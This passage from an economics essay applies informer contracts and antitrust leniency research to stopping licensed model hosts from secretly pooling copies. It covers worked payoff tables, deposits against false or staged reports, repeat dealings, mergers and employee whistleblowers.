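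3. The Traitor's contract is the client's offer to an informer. The second cloud waits until the ringleader has signed the secret contract, reports it to the client and only then signs it too. It sends the agreed wrong answer under the first contract and the correct one under the third. The client repays the deposit it loses for cheating and adds a reward.

Under the third contract, the client deposits the full amount in advance, so the informer can be sure of payment. The informer deposits the third party's fee and loses it if nobody cheated.

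The next table uses invented amounts that satisfy the paper's conditions. The client pays each cloud 10, doing the computation costs 8, and the third party charges 25. Each cloud deposits 40 with the job and 60 under the secret contract, and the bribe is 5.

| What the clouds do | Ringleader's profit | Other cloud's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both compute honestly | 2 | 2 |
| Both cheat, with no secret contract | 10 | 10 |
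| Only the ringleader cheats, with no secret contract | −40 | 17 |
| Both keep to the secret contract | 5 | 15 |
| The other cloud breaks the secret contract and answers honestly | 20 | −43 |
| The other cloud keeps to the secret contract but reports it | −45 | 22 |

Without the secret contract, a cloud does better by letting its partner cheat alone, earning 17 instead of 10. The secret contract removes that temptation by making honesty cost 43. But an informer earns 22, more than the 15 it would get for loyalty, because it has sent the agreed answer and so keeps both its second deposit and the bribe. The ringleader can foresee losing 45, so it does better not to propose the fraud. Dong and colleagues prove that honest computing is the only equilibrium if the job deposit exceeds the cost of computing plus the third party's fee.

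### Why model hosts are harder to divide

The proof relies on a third party that can repeat the calculation to establish who cheated. A platform has no equivalent check, because an answer from ten pooled copies can be just as good as one from a single copy. The informer therefore has to prove that the coalition exists.

The platform might test an informer's claim by sending a new, random prompt to the accused host's service. If the informer can show that the same prompt reached its own machines, the two hosts are almost certainly sharing queries. The platform could repeat this with every service the informer names. It would still have to check that the accused host was not just buying spare capacity from the informer. Nobody appears to have tried this method.

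Dong and colleagues also assume that only two companies are involved and that they deal with each other once. A coalition of ten has more ways to discipline its members. For example, its secret contract could make every member forfeit a bond whenever the platform punishes the coalition, whoever informed. In the cloud example, an informer would then lose its 60 and end up 38 worse off, so silence would pay again. But regular fingerprint tests make such a contract expensive, because hosts that sign it also risk their bonds at every test unless the contract can distinguish a test from a report.

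### False reports and staged coalitions

A host might falsely accuse a rival to collect the reward or to cause trouble. In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Spagnolo discusses proposals to pay only informers who bring "hard information", and the prompt test would provide some. The platform could also require a deposit that the informer loses if its report proves false. If a false report has a 1% chance of succeeding and the reward is $100,000, a deposit of just over $1,000 removes the expected profit. If the chance is 20%, the deposit has to be above $25,000.

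Two hosts could also stage a coalition so that one can report the other and share the reward. Hamaguchi and Kawagoe cite an experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues in which cartels formed most often when informers received a reward, contrary to the theory. The platform can make staged coalitions unprofitable by keeping the reward below the deposits that the other members actually lose. With deposits of $200,000, the reward would have to stay below $200,000 for a pair and $1.8 million for a coalition of ten. Both limits are well above the rewards in the first table. A fixed reward would be riskier where deposits vary, because a large host could recruit a partner with a $20,000 deposit and report it for a profit.

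Marx and colleagues describe a subtler abuse. If a company's cooperation over one product also affects how the authority treats its other products, the company may form a "sacrificial" cartel in a product of little value and report it to protect a more valuable cartel. A platform that licenses several models should therefore limit immunity to the coalition that the host reports.

### Hosts that deal with each other for years

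An informer gives up future gains from the coalition as well as present ones. In the example with complete trust, a member of a coalition of ten gains $80,200 between tests. Its total gain over the eight tests in a two-year licence is at most $642,000, and the reward would have to exceed this. For a coalition of three, the figure is $272,000. Both figures are within the limits set by the other members' deposits, and the real ones should be lower because each test may remove a member.

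Rewards for informers can still fail if hosts are patient. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) models companies that weigh the profits of closer collusion against a higher chance of detection. If the companies care enough about future profits, leniency has no effect or may even increase collusion. Hosts could likewise pool their copies on only some queries to reduce the risk each faces from the next test.

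A company that has used leniency once might join another cartel. According to the FREE Policy Brief *The Issue of Repeat Cartel Offences*, it is unclear whether leniency has prevented repeat offences or whether companies have learned to collude under it and even use it strategically. A platform could grant each corporate group immunity only once, but a host that had used its immunity would then have less reason to report a second coalition.

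### One owner behind all the copies

The scheme depends on members having separate interests. If one company controls all ten copies through false identities, it has no partner to betray it. Claiming the reward would only move money between its own accounts, less any deposits it forfeited.

Rewards may even encourage partners to become one company. Dong, Massa and Zaldokas (2019), in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, studied leniency laws that countries introduced between 1990 and 2012. The laws reduced companies' profit margins, but companies responded by merging more, which harmed the businesses they supplied. Marx and Zhou found a similar pattern among members of European cartels. Before leniency began in July 1996, there was about one merger or joint venture a year for every 40 cartels, and the rate more than doubled over the next 12 years. Zaldokas, in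 *How Effective Were Leniency Programs Globally?*, concludes that action against collusion may work only alongside strict merger review. A platform could require hosts to report mergers and surrender any extra copies, but it could not be sure that they had deleted the files.

The platform can still offer the reward to employees. A company that secretly runs ten copies needs engineers to set them up, and any of those engineers could report it. An engineer has no deposit to protect and gains little from the avoided royalties, but may lose their job and future work in the industry by reporting, so the reward would have to cover several years' pay. A company can reduce the risk by telling only a few people, and an owner who can run the whole service alone has no employees who could report it.
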